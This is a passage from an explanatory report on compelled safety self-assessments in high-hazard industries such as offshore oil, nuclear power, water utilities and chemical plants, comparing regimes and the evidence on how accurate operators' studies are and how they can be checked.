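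It is harder to say what would have happened offshore without the safety case. The operators of the three old platforms were already making large modifications, partly for commercial reasons. The Health and Safety Executive acknowledged that some of the predicted fall in risk came from changes to the production process that may have been unrelated to the safety case. Companies were also reducing crews and automating equipment, which left fewer people on the platforms who could be killed in an accident.

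The Aberdeen researchers asked 21 companies what had led them to change how they managed safety. Nine said the safety case regulations had directly influenced them, and ten of the other twelve named Lord Cullen's report as the main influence. The two influences overlap, because Cullen's first recommendation was a compulsory safety case. A company that read his report in 1990 and started work before the 1992 regulations was probably responding early to the same requirement. The regulations' effect therefore includes some changes made before they came into force, but not every change since Piper Alpha.

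Three of the large oil companies began using the safety case approach worldwide, including in countries that didn't require it, so they evidently thought the studies were worth doing for their own sake. But they did this only after Britain had required the studies there. Similarly, some organisations kept sending in climate reports after the government stopped ordering them to. Companies may have needed the requirement to see that the work was useful.

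Several managers told the researchers that calculating the risks had identified some that were previously unknown, but their answers don't include a count. Others found it hard to accept the results when they conflicted with their own experience. Nobody checked whether the managers or the calculations were right in those cases.

### Waiting for a disaster

Accident records hardly help in judging whether compelled studies prevent disasters, because disasters are so rare. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and compulsory studies, if they work, cut the risk by 70 per cent. (The frequency is invented, and the cut is the one that the British operators predicted.) The chance of 20 years without a disaster would be 74 per cent if the studies work and 37 per cent if they do nothing, so a quiet 20 years would be only twice as likely with effective studies as with useless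 ones.

To be reasonably sure the studies worked, we would want an accident-free period that had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring if they had done nothing. That takes about 60 years, by which time most of the platforms in the original comparison would have been scrapped. The wait is even longer for nuclear plants. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage, would have such an accident about once a century, and nobody could tell within a lifetime whether the rate had fallen to once in two centuries.

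The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) argues that safety rules meant to prevent already rare failures are inherently difficult to assess. As in aviation, trends in minor incidents may not help much either.

American pipelines show why counts of repairs can't replace the missing evidence. Federal rules require pipeline companies to run *integrity management* programmes, in which they look for defects in their pipes, assess them, and decide which to remove or repair first. The government reasons that pipelines differ too much in design and surroundings for a regulator to identify every danger itself. According to the Transportation Research Board, critics worry that companies will respond perfunctorily or unevenly.

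A company that follows these rules well will repair many defects, so the number of repairs shows that it is looking for defects and fixing them. But some of those defects would never have caused a leak, and ordinary maintenance would have caught others in time. If a company repairs 1,000 defects and 10 of them would otherwise have burst, the programme prevented 10 ruptures, but no one can tell which 10 by watching the repaired pipe. Leaving a random sample of defects unrepaired would let researchers estimate how many repairs prevented a failure, but no regulator could allow it. The next best test is to compare failures from defects that inspections can detect on similar pipelines inside and outside the programme. If the programme works, those failures should fall faster where the rules apply, while failures with other causes, such as an excavator hitting the pipe, should change by about the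 same amount in both groups.

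## How are compelled self-assessment regimes designed?

Disasters are too rare to show which kind of compelled study prevents the most of them, so regulators design these regimes without much evidence about results. A regulator that wants operators to study their hazards has to decide:

- who must do the study, and what triggers it
- whether to prescribe a method and define the key terms
- how much of the study to look at, and whether to make operators wait for its acceptance before they start work
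- how often operators must renew the study
- whether they must fix what they find
- what to publish, and whether anyone may use the findings against the operator

### When to leave the measures to the operator

Compelled self-assessment is a form of management-based regulation, which Coglianese and Lazer compare with two other approaches. A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a certain fire wall on every oil platform, which works when operators are similar enough for one design to suit them all. Or it can set a target, such as a limit on gas leaks, which works when the regulator can measure whether operators meet it. Management-based rules suit industries where operators differ and results are hard to measure, as they are when the aim is to prevent rare disasters.

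The Transportation Research Board classes such rules as *macro-means* because they govern how an operator manages its risks as a whole. A law that makes operators pay for the harm they cause is a *macro-ends* rule. The Board considers the choice between types of rule to depend on the industry and its activities, the regulator's resources and skills, and the wider legal setting. It compared pipeline and offshore regulation in several countries to illustrate these factors, and did not try to rank the regimes by safety.

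Offshore oil is a good candidate on all three counts. Its installations are complicated and differ from one another, British law already puts a general duty of safety on employers, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has specialists who can read the studies. HSE's review, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), found that the current rules affected no small businesses. Drinking water is harder because it has thousands of operators, some of which serve only a small town.

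### Four regimes

The table compares the British offshore rules with three other regimes. The American nuclear column describes the 1988 letter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the same power again in March 2012, after the Fukushima accident, to make plants reassess their earthquake and flood hazards. The water column describes America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. The last column describes the European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022, which each member state applies through its own law.

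| | British offshore safety case | American nuclear letter | American water act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Operators and owners of oil and gas installations | Holders of a power reactor licence or construction permit | Community water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Operators that a government identifies as critical, in sectors such as energy and health |
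| **Trigger** | Wanting to run an installation | The letter | Deadlines in the act | Notice from the government, with nine months to finish |
| **Method and terms** | Operator chooses the method; the law defines a major accident | Choice of accepted methods; "vulnerability" undefined | Operator chooses the method; the act lists what to cover | Operator chooses the method; the directive lists kinds of risk |
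| **What the regulator sees** | The whole case | The results | A certificate | What it asks for |
| **Acceptance before operation** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Renewal** | Thorough review at least every five years | None | Every five years | At least every four years |
| **Must finds be fixed?** | Yes, as far as reasonably practicable | Only if the Commission orders it | No, but the utility must write an emergency plan | Yes, with proportionate measures |
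| **Publication** | No general duty | Results and summaries | None | No general duty |
| **Use against the operator** | Prosecution for departing from the case or breaching the general duty | Grounds for changing or revoking the licence | Little, as EPA doesn't receive the study | Orders and national penalties |

The European regime is too new to have produced results. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical operators, and a company notified on that day has until April 2027 to finish its first study.

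### Choosing a method

A fixed method lets a regulator compare one operator with another, but it may fit some of them badly. Britain has moved towards giving operators more choice. The 1992 offshore regulations required a "suitable and sufficient" calculation of certain risks. Jon Hudson, an HSE official, reported in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that in the first year of assessments companies were unsure how much calculation this meant, and that some took it to mean none. Most calculated more than the rule required, because they found the figures useful for deciding which improvements to make first.

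New regulations in 2005 dropped the specific requirement. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, published in March 2006, explains what its staff looked for instead. The operator has to use a systematic process to find every reasonably foreseeable hazard that could cause a major accident, including accidents that would harm only a few people. It then has to evaluate the risks, list further measures that might reduce them, judge which are reasonably practicable and explain when it will carry them out. Calculation may still be appropriate for some of this, but the operator has to judge how much, and HSE can disagree.

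This freedom makes the definitions more important. British law defines a major accident, so an operator can't leave out an explosion hazard by calling it an anomaly. The American nuclear companies could leave out a problem in a similar way, by not calling it a "vulnerability". The water act has no comparable term because utilities don't report their findings to EPA.

### From a certificate to a full study

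Regimes differ most in what the regulator sees. Under the water act, a utility must assess the risks to its system from natural hazards and deliberate attacks, including cyberattacks. It then sends EPA a certificate that identifies the utility, gives the date and states that it has done the assessment. A utility could therefore discover that its generator is in a basement that might flood, and truthfully certify that it had finished the assessment, without telling EPA about the problem.

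Congress had previously required more than a certificate. A 2002 law on bioterrorism made water systems above the same size send EPA full copies of their vulnerability assessments, which EPA had to keep secret. A national file of weak points in the water supply would be very useful to an attacker, which is a decent argument for not collecting the assessments. But EPA can't tell a deep study from a shallow one by reading the certificate.

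Under the nuclear letter, the Commission received each plant's results but not the detailed documentation. The European directive lets an authority demand information, inspect sites and order an audit, so what it sees depends on how much it asks for.

British offshore operators must submit the whole safety case and wait for a decision. In Hudson's account, HSE staff first checked that a case contained enough information to assess. Specialists then examined it topic by topic under a case manager, who recommended acceptance or rejection. If a specialist found something that might prevent acceptance, HSE raised it with the company in a formal note. HSE promised not to reject any case before the company had a chance to respond, and it told both the company and the workforce its decision.

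HSE and the industry chose 64 cases to assess first so that early lessons could be shared, and companies then applied those lessons to their other cases. Hudson admits that HSE assessed some matters too closely, had specialists duplicating one another's work and issued so many formal notes that they caused confusion. HSE began raising problems by telephone or letter first and issuing formal notes only for those that remained.

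Requiring acceptance makes delay expensive for the owner of a new platform, who loses income until HSE's questions are answered. A nuclear plant that was already running, by contrast, could keep selling electricity while the Commission read its results. But requiring acceptance also puts pressure on the regulator. HSE had to finish more than 210 cases for existing installations by the 1995 deadline, and rejecting one would have meant stopping a working installation. A regulator in that position may prefer to accept a case in return for promises from the owner.

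### Renewal and repair

A study can be accurate when the operator writes it and wrong a few years later. Hudson mentions an accepted safety case that used the platform's original drawings to show how the force of an explosion would escape. The operator had since modified the platform and added equipment, so the case described a layout that no longer existed, and its conclusions about risk were in doubt. HSE found this when it compared the case with the installation after accepting it.

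British operators originally had to submit a new case every three years. Since 2005, one case has lasted for the life of the installation, including its dismantling. The operator must review the case thoroughly every five years and get HSE's acceptance before making any significant change. Operators no longer have to rewrite chapters about equipment that hasn't changed, but the regime relies on them to recognise which changes are significant. Thompson and Taylor note that once HSE has accepted a case, it can comment only on significant changes and on failures to follow the case.

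The American nuclear regulator set no date for plants to repeat their examinations. A single study may be enough to find missing bolts, but it leaves the regulator with outdated results when estimates of the hazard change, as they did for earthquakes.

Some laws require a plan without requiring anyone to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer discuss a Massachusetts law that makes companies work out how they could use less of a toxic chemical but lets them decide against doing it. Such a law relies on managers finding savings they had overlooked, so it is a weak tool for a hazard that costs the operator more to fix than to ignore.

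In the British regime, the operator must show that it has taken or will take suitable measures. Hudson regards the programme of planned improvements as one of the most important parts of a safety case. In some early cases, operators found a high risk that a major fire would overwhelm the crew's refuge and tried to justify it by giving the crew breathing apparatus. HSE instead wanted a combination of changes, such as better fire protection, less flammable material on board and fewer people present during dangerous work. It also considered what would protect the crew until the permanent work was finished. One operator closed part of its living quarters and housed people on a floating platform, linked by a bridge, while it prepared a major upgrade.

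The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also order changes, but its own rules generally required it to show that the gain in safety justified the cost. So a company that reported a problem that was expensive to fix didn't automatically have to fix it. This may have made companies more willing to report such problems but left some of them unfixed.

### Hopkins's conditions

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins lists five features that a safety case regime needs in order to work, drawing mainly on British and Australian experience offshore. The operator must manage hazards systematically, involve its workforce and make its case to the regulator. The regulator must be competent, independent and well resourced. The law must put a general duty on the operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

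US federal rules already require companies that run onshore chemical plants and refineries to do a hazard analysis much like the one in a safety case, and to consult employees about it. But the companies don't have to persuade a regulator that the analysis is good enough before they start operating.

Hopkins emphasizes the regulator's role most. He argues that many governments have made the serious mistake of thinking they need only pass the law. The regulator has to know enough to find the flaws in a safety case, or acceptance becomes a formality. He draws this lesson from the Nimrod aircraft, whose safety case no outside regulator examined. The regulator also has work to do after accepting a case. An ordinary inspector might check that a pump runs and that its paperwork is up to date, but a safety case inspector has to check that the controls described in the case are in place and would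 stop the accidents they are meant to stop. Such inspectors need to understand how accidents happen and to talk to company risk managers as equals, so Hopkins expects that governments will have to pay them much more than they usually pay regulatory staff.

James Watson, who directed the American offshore regulator, apparently disagreed. Hopkins cites a newspaper column in which Watson said of his agency's new safety management rules, "We will do very few audits ourselves." He feared that companies would leave safety to the government if it checked their work. The worry is reasonable, because a manager who expects an inspector to find every mistake may look less carefully. But if nobody checks, a careless operator has little reason to improve, and the agency cannot find out which operators are careless.

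The general duty matters because no set of rules covers everything. In 2009, the American workplace safety agency proposed fining the oil company BP $87 million for failing to reduce risks at its Texas City refinery, the site of an earlier disaster. The dispute was partly about old pressure-relief valves that did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that most American refineries had similar valves. Hopkins argues that this reply would have been irrelevant under a general duty, because the question would have been whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable.

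American law has a general duty, but it covers only recognised hazards that are causing, or are "likely" to cause, death or serious injury. A refinery normally has several safeguards against an explosion. Removing one raises the risk but does not make an explosion likely, so the duty rarely applies to the gradual loss of protection that precedes many disasters.

"Reasonably practicable" is a vague phrase. The usual legal test is that an operator must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Courts often look at what good companies in the industry do, which makes the test easier to apply but less demanding when the whole industry has neglected a hazard.

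Hopkins's list of five features is the judgement of an experienced observer who has studied several disasters closely. He doesn't compare regimes that differ in only one feature, so his evidence can't show how much each contributes. His case for a competent regulator is still persuasive, because HSE's specialists got operators to make changes that their own safety cases had not included.

### Eight hundred pages

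A safety case can also become a document that nobody on the platform reads. Thompson and Taylor, two consultants who want to keep the regime, complain of cases that run to 800 or 1,000 pages. They see a drift from challenging how an installation is designed and run towards ticking boxes, which they call "at best ill-advised and at worst dangerous". The number of offshore safety case regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015.

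Much of the length comes from how HSE reads a case. One specialist wants the size of each relief valve and another wants a diagram of the electrical system. HSE's 2006 principles require a case to be self-contained, so the operator can't simply refer these specialists to its files. Operators also have to show that they comply with rules on matters such as room temperature, windows and lavatories, which affect the crew's comfort and health but have little to do with explosions.

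A change in the 2005 regulations may have encouraged the drift. Operators previously had to show specifically that they had reduced major accident risks as far as reasonably practicable. The new regulations instead required them to show that they complied with the law, which includes that duty. HSE insisted that this did not lower the standard, and legally it seems to be right. But someone asked to show compliance may well list the rules and write a paragraph under each.

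Thompson and Taylor suggest a short version of the safety case for the workforce, and a main document that refers to the company's databases for details. The short version seems sensible. Relying on databases is riskier, because their contents can change after HSE has accepted the case, and HSE would need a record of what it had accepted.

HSE's 2020 review partly supports the complaint. Operators and inspectors said that new European requirements had made safety cases longer, and they didn't think the 2015 regulations had increased protection for workers specifically. HSE promised better guidance but found no opportunity to reduce the burden on business. Neither the review nor Thompson and Taylor measured whether installations with long safety cases are less safe, so it is plausible but unproven that long safety cases cause harm.

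Hudson describes a related problem from the regime's first year, when many cases failed to connect the hazards they identified with the improvements they proposed. This was partly because different people, including outside consultants, had written different sections. A company can hire consultants to write competent chapters on fire and evacuation without any of its own managers having thought about the two together.

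### Old studies in company files

A regulator can also offer operators better terms for being frank, as EPA tried with chemical companies in 1991. Since 1977, anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States has had to tell EPA immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk. The duty covers what companies know and doesn't require them to run tests. EPA found that some companies had studies showing serious effects, such as tumours in animals, but had wrongly decided not to report them after weighing the other evidence.

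Some companies complained that EPA's very high penalties discouraged them from auditing past studies, since an audit might turn up proof that they had been breaking the law for years. In February 1991, EPA responded with a one-time offer, set out in *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up would search its files for unreported studies and pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million in total. EPA would then drop any other civil penalty for reporting those studies late. EPA also said it intended to actively pursue violations by companies that did not sign up.

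This is close to the discount for confessing that Kaplow and Shavell recommend. The cap also gave a company with a large archive good reason to submit any study it was unsure about. The company would reach the $1 million cap with 67 human studies or 167 of the others, and it paid nothing for any further study. It could still face the full penalty for a study it wrongly left out.

EPA anticipated this, writing in April 1991 that it did not want companies to treat a "data dump" as their best course. It promised them a guide to what was reportable, built around about 150 past examples. The same notice, *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), also eased the terms. The February agreement had required a company to accept that each study it submitted was a violation, but a company could now pay without admitting or denying one. If the company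 later broke the same rule, EPA would count everything it had submitted as a single prior violation. The notice also moved the deadline for finishing the search from October 1991 to the end of February 1992.

By 1996, 123 companies had reached settlements, according to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. It is less clear how many studies they handed over. EPA counts 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, but that total includes ordinary reports as well as studies from the programme, so it is only an upper limit.

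The programme provides evidence about whether companies will report hazards they already know about, but not about whether they will look for new ones. The companies already had the studies and a legal duty to report them, and EPA changed only the penalty for admitting that they hadn't. A company that had never tested its chemicals had no test results to report. Nearly all substantial-risk reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because, according to EPA, they can afford toxicity tests.

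Two later cases suggest that companies will report many old failings when the penalty is small and known in advance, although both accounts come from EPA describing its own successes. EPA filed a complaint against the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in 1998, and the settlement committed the company to auditing its other sites, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. Hewlett-Packard paid the full amount and submitted nine reports of substantial risk. Each would have been a million-dollar case without the cap, according to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*. The other case concerned nitrates, which many factories had left out of their reports to a public register of toxic releases. Nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 facilities and pay a little over $1.4 million in total, or about $2,400 per company. They disclosed 420 million pounds of nitrates,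 and the share of required reports that EPA received rose from 60 to 98 per cent, according to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*.

EPA has also encouraged candour by not routinely asking companies for their environmental audit reports, a practice it restated in its 1995 audit policy. The policy offered relief to companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations. It excluded repeated violations and those that caused actual harm, and companies could still face criminal charges. In the British offshore regime, by contrast, HSE insists on reading the whole study. EPA's approach gives a company less reason to fear writing down what it finds, but leaves EPA dependent on what the company chooses to disclose.

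Someone also has to read the reports. EPA (2025) announced in October that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices of chemical risk. The agency now expects about 552 a year, so the backlog equaled more than five years of notices. After reviewing them, EPA sent over 900 to other parts of the agency.

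## How accurate are infrastructure operators' own assessments, and who can check them?

A regulator that receives a hazard study still has to decide how far to believe it. Somebody other than the author can test four things, which get harder in this order:

1. whether the operator did the study
2. whether the data in it are true
3. whether its conclusions follow from the data
4. whether it leaves out a major hazard

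For the imaginary pumping station, a clerk with a checklist could do the first test. The second requires a visit to check that the generator is in the location given in the study. The third requires an engineer who notices that the author multiplied two failure rates as if they were independent, although a single flood could cause both failures. The fourth requires someone who thinks of the river, which the study omits.

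### Did the operator do the study?

American water utilities keep their risk assessments and emergency plans and send EPA only a certificate. The first certificates were due in 2020 and 2021. A certificate is about the easiest thing to check for, yet the EPA Office of Inspector General (2022), the agency's internal watchdog, found that 19 per cent of utilities, serving 40 million people, had not certified. The office also recommended that EPA review the assessments and plans themselves, but EPA disagreed.

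A signed certificate does not prove that an assessment is complete. When EPA inspectors visited utilities and read the documents, they often found them incomplete. According to EPA's *Enforcement Alert* (2024), more than 70 per cent of the systems inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements, for example by leaving out required sections. Some assessments had not considered how well the utility's systems would withstand an attack. Inspectors also found unchanged default passwords, a single login for all staff, and former employees who still had access.

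EPA didn't say how many systems it had inspected or how it chose them. If inspectors went first to utilities they already suspected, the national share in breach is lower. If the inspected systems were typical, at most 19 in every 100 had never certified, and at least 51 had certified but were still in breach. More than 60 per cent of the certificates would then be for an inadequate assessment or plan.

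The 70 per cent figure is now more than two years old, and EPA has since published counts of its checks rather than a new percentage. According to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, 206 of its on-site inspections covered these rules in fiscal 2024, and it made 179 checks in fiscal 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), a briefing for Congress, still relied on the 2024 figure in August 2026. According to the briefing, about 19 per cent of the country's 49,500 community water systems are large enough for the rules to apply, which is roughly 9,400 systems. Each of these utilities must renew its assessment every five years, but at 179 checks a year, EPA would need about 52 years to reach them all.

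A checker can sometimes look for the hazard itself instead of reviewing paperwork. In 2024 the Inspector General's staff did this for 1,062 water systems, each serving at least 50,000 people. Their *Management Implication Report* calls the method passive, meaning that they didn't need to enter a utility or ask for its help. They found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 systems, which serve about 26.6 million people. That is 9 per cent of the systems, but it isn't comparable with the 70 per cent from inspections. A scan from outside can't detect a shared login in a control room, and an inspector can fault a utility for a missing chapter even if its computers are secure.

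The scan also doesn't show whether the 97 utilities' own assessments had identified the weaknesses. That would be the most useful thing to know, and finding out would be easy if EPA held the assessments. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when water systems in at least seven states reported cyberattacks.

### Are the data true?

The best test of operators' data comes from a programme meant to keep terrorists from using chemical plants as weapons. Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security has required any facility that holds more than a set quantity of certain chemicals to fill in an online questionnaire. By 2015 about 37,000 facilities had done so, and the department had classed about 2,900 of them as high-risk, which required them to write a security plan and accept inspections.

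For toxic chemicals, much depended on the Distance of Concern, the radius within which a short exposure to the escaping cloud could kill or seriously injure people. Each facility calculated this distance with a free tool on EPA's website and reported the result. The department checked the figure only for facilities it had already classed as high-risk. A facility that reported too short a distance could therefore avoid that classification, and with it the check that would have caught the mistake.

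In *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the figures that the department hadn't. It drew 475 facilities at random from the 36,811 that had filed, and found 91 with toxic chemicals above the threshold. For each of the 91, it entered the chemical, quantity and terrain type that the facility had reported into the same EPA tool, then compared the result with the distance the facility had reported. One plant with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia had reported 0.9 miles. The correct distance was at least 2.4 miles, a radius that covers seven times the area.

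GAO's main finding was that at least 44 per cent of facilities with toxic chemicals had misreported the distance, a figure they were required to provide. It calculated this by dividing the low end of its range for facilities in error (2,798) by the low end of its range for all facilities with toxic chemicals (6,409). Its central estimates, 4,173 and 7,749, give 54 per cent.

Most of these errors probably didn't matter much. The distance is one of several factors the department considers, and when officials reran the cases in the sample, they thought only one facility might be in the wrong category. That suggests about 85 facilities nationally, though the estimate ranges from 2 to 543. GAO couldn't check the officials' calculation because it had no access to their software.

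The method also could not detect a false inventory, because GAO relied on the chemicals and quantities that facilities reported. It could catch a miscalculation, but a plant that held twice the ammonia it reported would have passed. The test required little effort, since the department already had everything it needed to run it on every facility in its files, but the department had not done so. GAO's later *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) reports that the department had by then set up a quality review to verify what facilities reported, and GAO marked its recommendation as carried out.

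GAO's audit also found that officials, after comparing their files with EPA's, wrote to about 3,300 facilities that seemed never to have filled in the questionnaire. Nearly half had already done so, but 1,056 were required to and had not. Only 24 of those proved to be high-risk. Of 69 high-risk facilities whose inspection reports GAO read, 34 had missed a deadline for at least one security measure promised in their approved plans. Even an accurate plan can mislead if the operator hasn't carried it out.

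### Do the conclusions follow?

A study can use decent data and still be badly reasoned. The standard example is the safety case for the British air force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire in flight in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The Ministry of Defence owned the safety case, but the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work under contract, and QinetiQ was supposed to be the independent adviser.

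Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot air duct. The safety case covered the compartment that the duct ran through, but the analysts treated a serious fire there as improbable. He believed a competent safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the loss.

He traced the bad reasoning to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years. People who already believed this treated the analysis as paperwork. But the aircraft had changed, since its refuelling equipment dated only from the Falklands War of 1982. Even for an unchanged aircraft, 30 good years would be weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen, as with the flood at the pumping station.

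The checks on the assessment also failed. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that it had deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer. Anyone who read the reports closely could have seen how much was unfinished, but QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading them. A competent engineer with enough time could therefore carry out the third test, but appointing an independent adviser doesn't guarantee that anyone has done so.

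Nimrod became famous because an aircraft crashed, and a reviewer who knows where the fire started will find the relevant page much more damning than it looked in 2004. We can't judge from one disaster how common such reasoning is. British offshore inspectors sent operators hundreds of formal notes, which suggests that weak points in safety cases were common, though few were of the most serious kind.

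### Is a major hazard missing?

The fourth test is the hardest because a reader can't find an omission by checking what is on the page. Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, shows that many competent people can miss the same thing. In February 2017, water tore a large hole in the concrete chute of its main spillway. Operators reduced the flow, the lake rose, and water went over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside below it eroded so fast that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to evacuate.

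An independent team of engineers published its *Independent Forensic Team Report* on the failure in January 2018. The chute's slab was thin and cracked above its drains, and parts of it rested on badly weathered rock. Water got through the cracks and joints, built up pressure underneath and lifted a section of slab. The flow then eroded the ground below. The cracks had appeared soon after construction, and people came to regard them and the heavy drain flow as normal.

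State inspectors visited the dam regularly, and federal rules required a review by outside consultants every five years. In later reviews, the consultants also held workshops to list ways the dam might fail. But they never thoroughly compared the spillway's original design and geology with modern practice, although the records existed. Each review relied on earlier ones and on what an inspector could see from the surface. The forensic team blamed long-running failures by the owner, the regulators and the profession in general, rather than one person's mistake.

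Oroville complicates the case for compelled studies more than Nimrod does. The law required the reviews, reputable outsiders carried them out, and there is no suggestion that they hid anything, but the reviews did not go deep enough. Requiring the same kind of review more often would have produced more reports that missed the same weakness.

Comparing hazard lists from two teams that worked independently can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards at a site and another lists 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80 per cent. If it found 80 per cent of all the hazards, there are 25 in total. The two lists together name 23, so both teams missed about two. The method fails when both teams tend to miss the same hazards, because their lists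 then overlap more and the estimate is too low. At Oroville, successive reviewers shared their predecessors' conclusions, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. A new team has to start from the original drawings for the comparison to be of much use.

### Do the errors favour the operator?

Incentive theory predicts that operators will err on the side that saves them money. GAO's chemical test gives only faint support for this. By its central estimates, 57 per cent of the facilities that misreported the distance had made it too short. Random errors would make about half too short, and with so few facilities in the sample, the difference could easily be chance. Some of the short distances may also have been unintentional. EPA's rules let a plant count walls and dikes that would contain a spill, but the security programme's guidance did not, so a plant that copied its EPA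 figure would have understated the distance without meaning to.

Banks provide much better evidence, because their predictions can soon be compared with actual results. Regulators require banks to hold *capital*, money from shareholders that can absorb losses. Many large banks are allowed to use their own models to estimate the risks that determine how much capital they need. A lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital, which is cheaper for it.

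*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied the trading desks of large banks. Each day a bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate bank should exceed its stated loss about 0.6 times a quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), it exceeded its stated loss more than one additional time in the next quarter. Banks understated their risk most when they were short of capital and when the financial system as a whole was under stress. Market turmoil might both shrink a bank's equity and cause surprising losses, so the economists also used a threshold in the rules at which the benefit of understating risk jumps. Those results also suggested that banks understated risk when they had more to gain from it.

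*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines business loans in Germany. After new rules arrived in 2007, banks moved their loans to their own risk models in stages, so for a while the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others under fixed rules. Banks underpredicted default rates by roughly half a percentage point to one point on the loans where their estimates determined the capital, but not on the others. They also charged higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, which suggests that loan officers' judgment of the risk was more accurate than the models' estimates.

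This is a strong design because it compares loans within the same bank. It isolates the effect of letting an operator's own number decide what it has to pay. It doesn't isolate the effect of the duty to report or the depth of study, because all of these banks were regulated and had to assess their borrowers anyway.

Operators of dams and oil platforms are tempted to understate risk, as banks are. An offshore operator that estimates a lower risk may avoid an expensive repair, much as a bank avoids raising capital. The size of the effect in banking doesn't carry over to infrastructure, because it depends on how much money is at stake and how likely a false estimate is to be discovered. Bankers' errors show up within a day or a few years. Understating is safer for an operator who says that an explosion will happen once in 10,000 years, because he will be retired long before anyone can contradict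 him. But an engineer who understates the risk of an explosion may be putting colleagues in danger, and most people would find that harder to do than understating a default rate.

Operators of physical infrastructure also sometimes overestimate risk. The assessments for the 13 offshore platforms in the British evaluation predicted far more deaths than the industry's record would suggest, unless those platforms were unusually dangerous. Operators lose little by overstating risks they have already decided to fix, and may even want to, since it makes the repairs look more impressive. A regulator would do well to check hardest where a small change in a number would save the operator a large expense.

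### Looking for evidence that it is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that a study can be biased towards finding a system safe even if its author has no money at stake. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe and to explain away the rest. Somebody writing a safety case, whose task is to argue that a system is safe, will collect reasons to think so. Leveson would rather have engineers assume that the system can cause a disaster and work out how. She also complains that advocates of safety cases have mostly offered opinions about them instead of data on whether they work.

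Nimrod fits her description very well, and Haddon-Cave partly agreed. He wanted to keep the documents but rename them "risk cases" to remind authors what they should look for, though a new title seems unlikely to do much by itself.

A better reply is that a good safety case, of the kind HSE expects from offshore operators, already includes the search for hazards that Leveson wants. Her objection then applies mainly to the argument that follows the search. It is still partly right there, because an author who knows what the argument must conclude may stop searching a little early.

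Others answer that a competent regulator, of the kind Hopkins wants, can supply the scepticism from outside. But a regulator mostly responds to what the operator has written, so it is better placed to challenge a weak claim than to notice a missing hazard.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed a different form of argument, *eliminative argumentation*, in which the author lists the reasons why each claim might be false and then tries to rule them out one by one. For the pumping station, doubts about the claim "the generator will start in a power cut" would include stale fuel, a flat battery and water in the basement. A reader can see which doubts the author has dealt with and which remain. This makes contrary evidence harder to forget, but an author who never thinks of the river will not list it as a doubt.

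Researchers could investigate this dispute by giving two groups of engineers the same design with planted faults, asking one group to show that it is safe and the other to show how it could fail, and counting the faults each group finds. Until there is good evidence of that kind, Leveson's point is a sensible reason to assign someone to attack the safety case, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases.

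### Changing who pays the auditor

Regulators with too few inspectors often rely on private auditors, whom the operator usually picks and pays. An auditor who reports bad news may not get hired again. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to be audited every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial there.

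The trial covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others the researchers and the state regulator made several changes at once:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund
- they sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements
- in the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings

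Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that some were invented.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. In response, plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Very few other studies of inspection systems have shown that better checking reduces the hazard itself as well as making reports more accurate.

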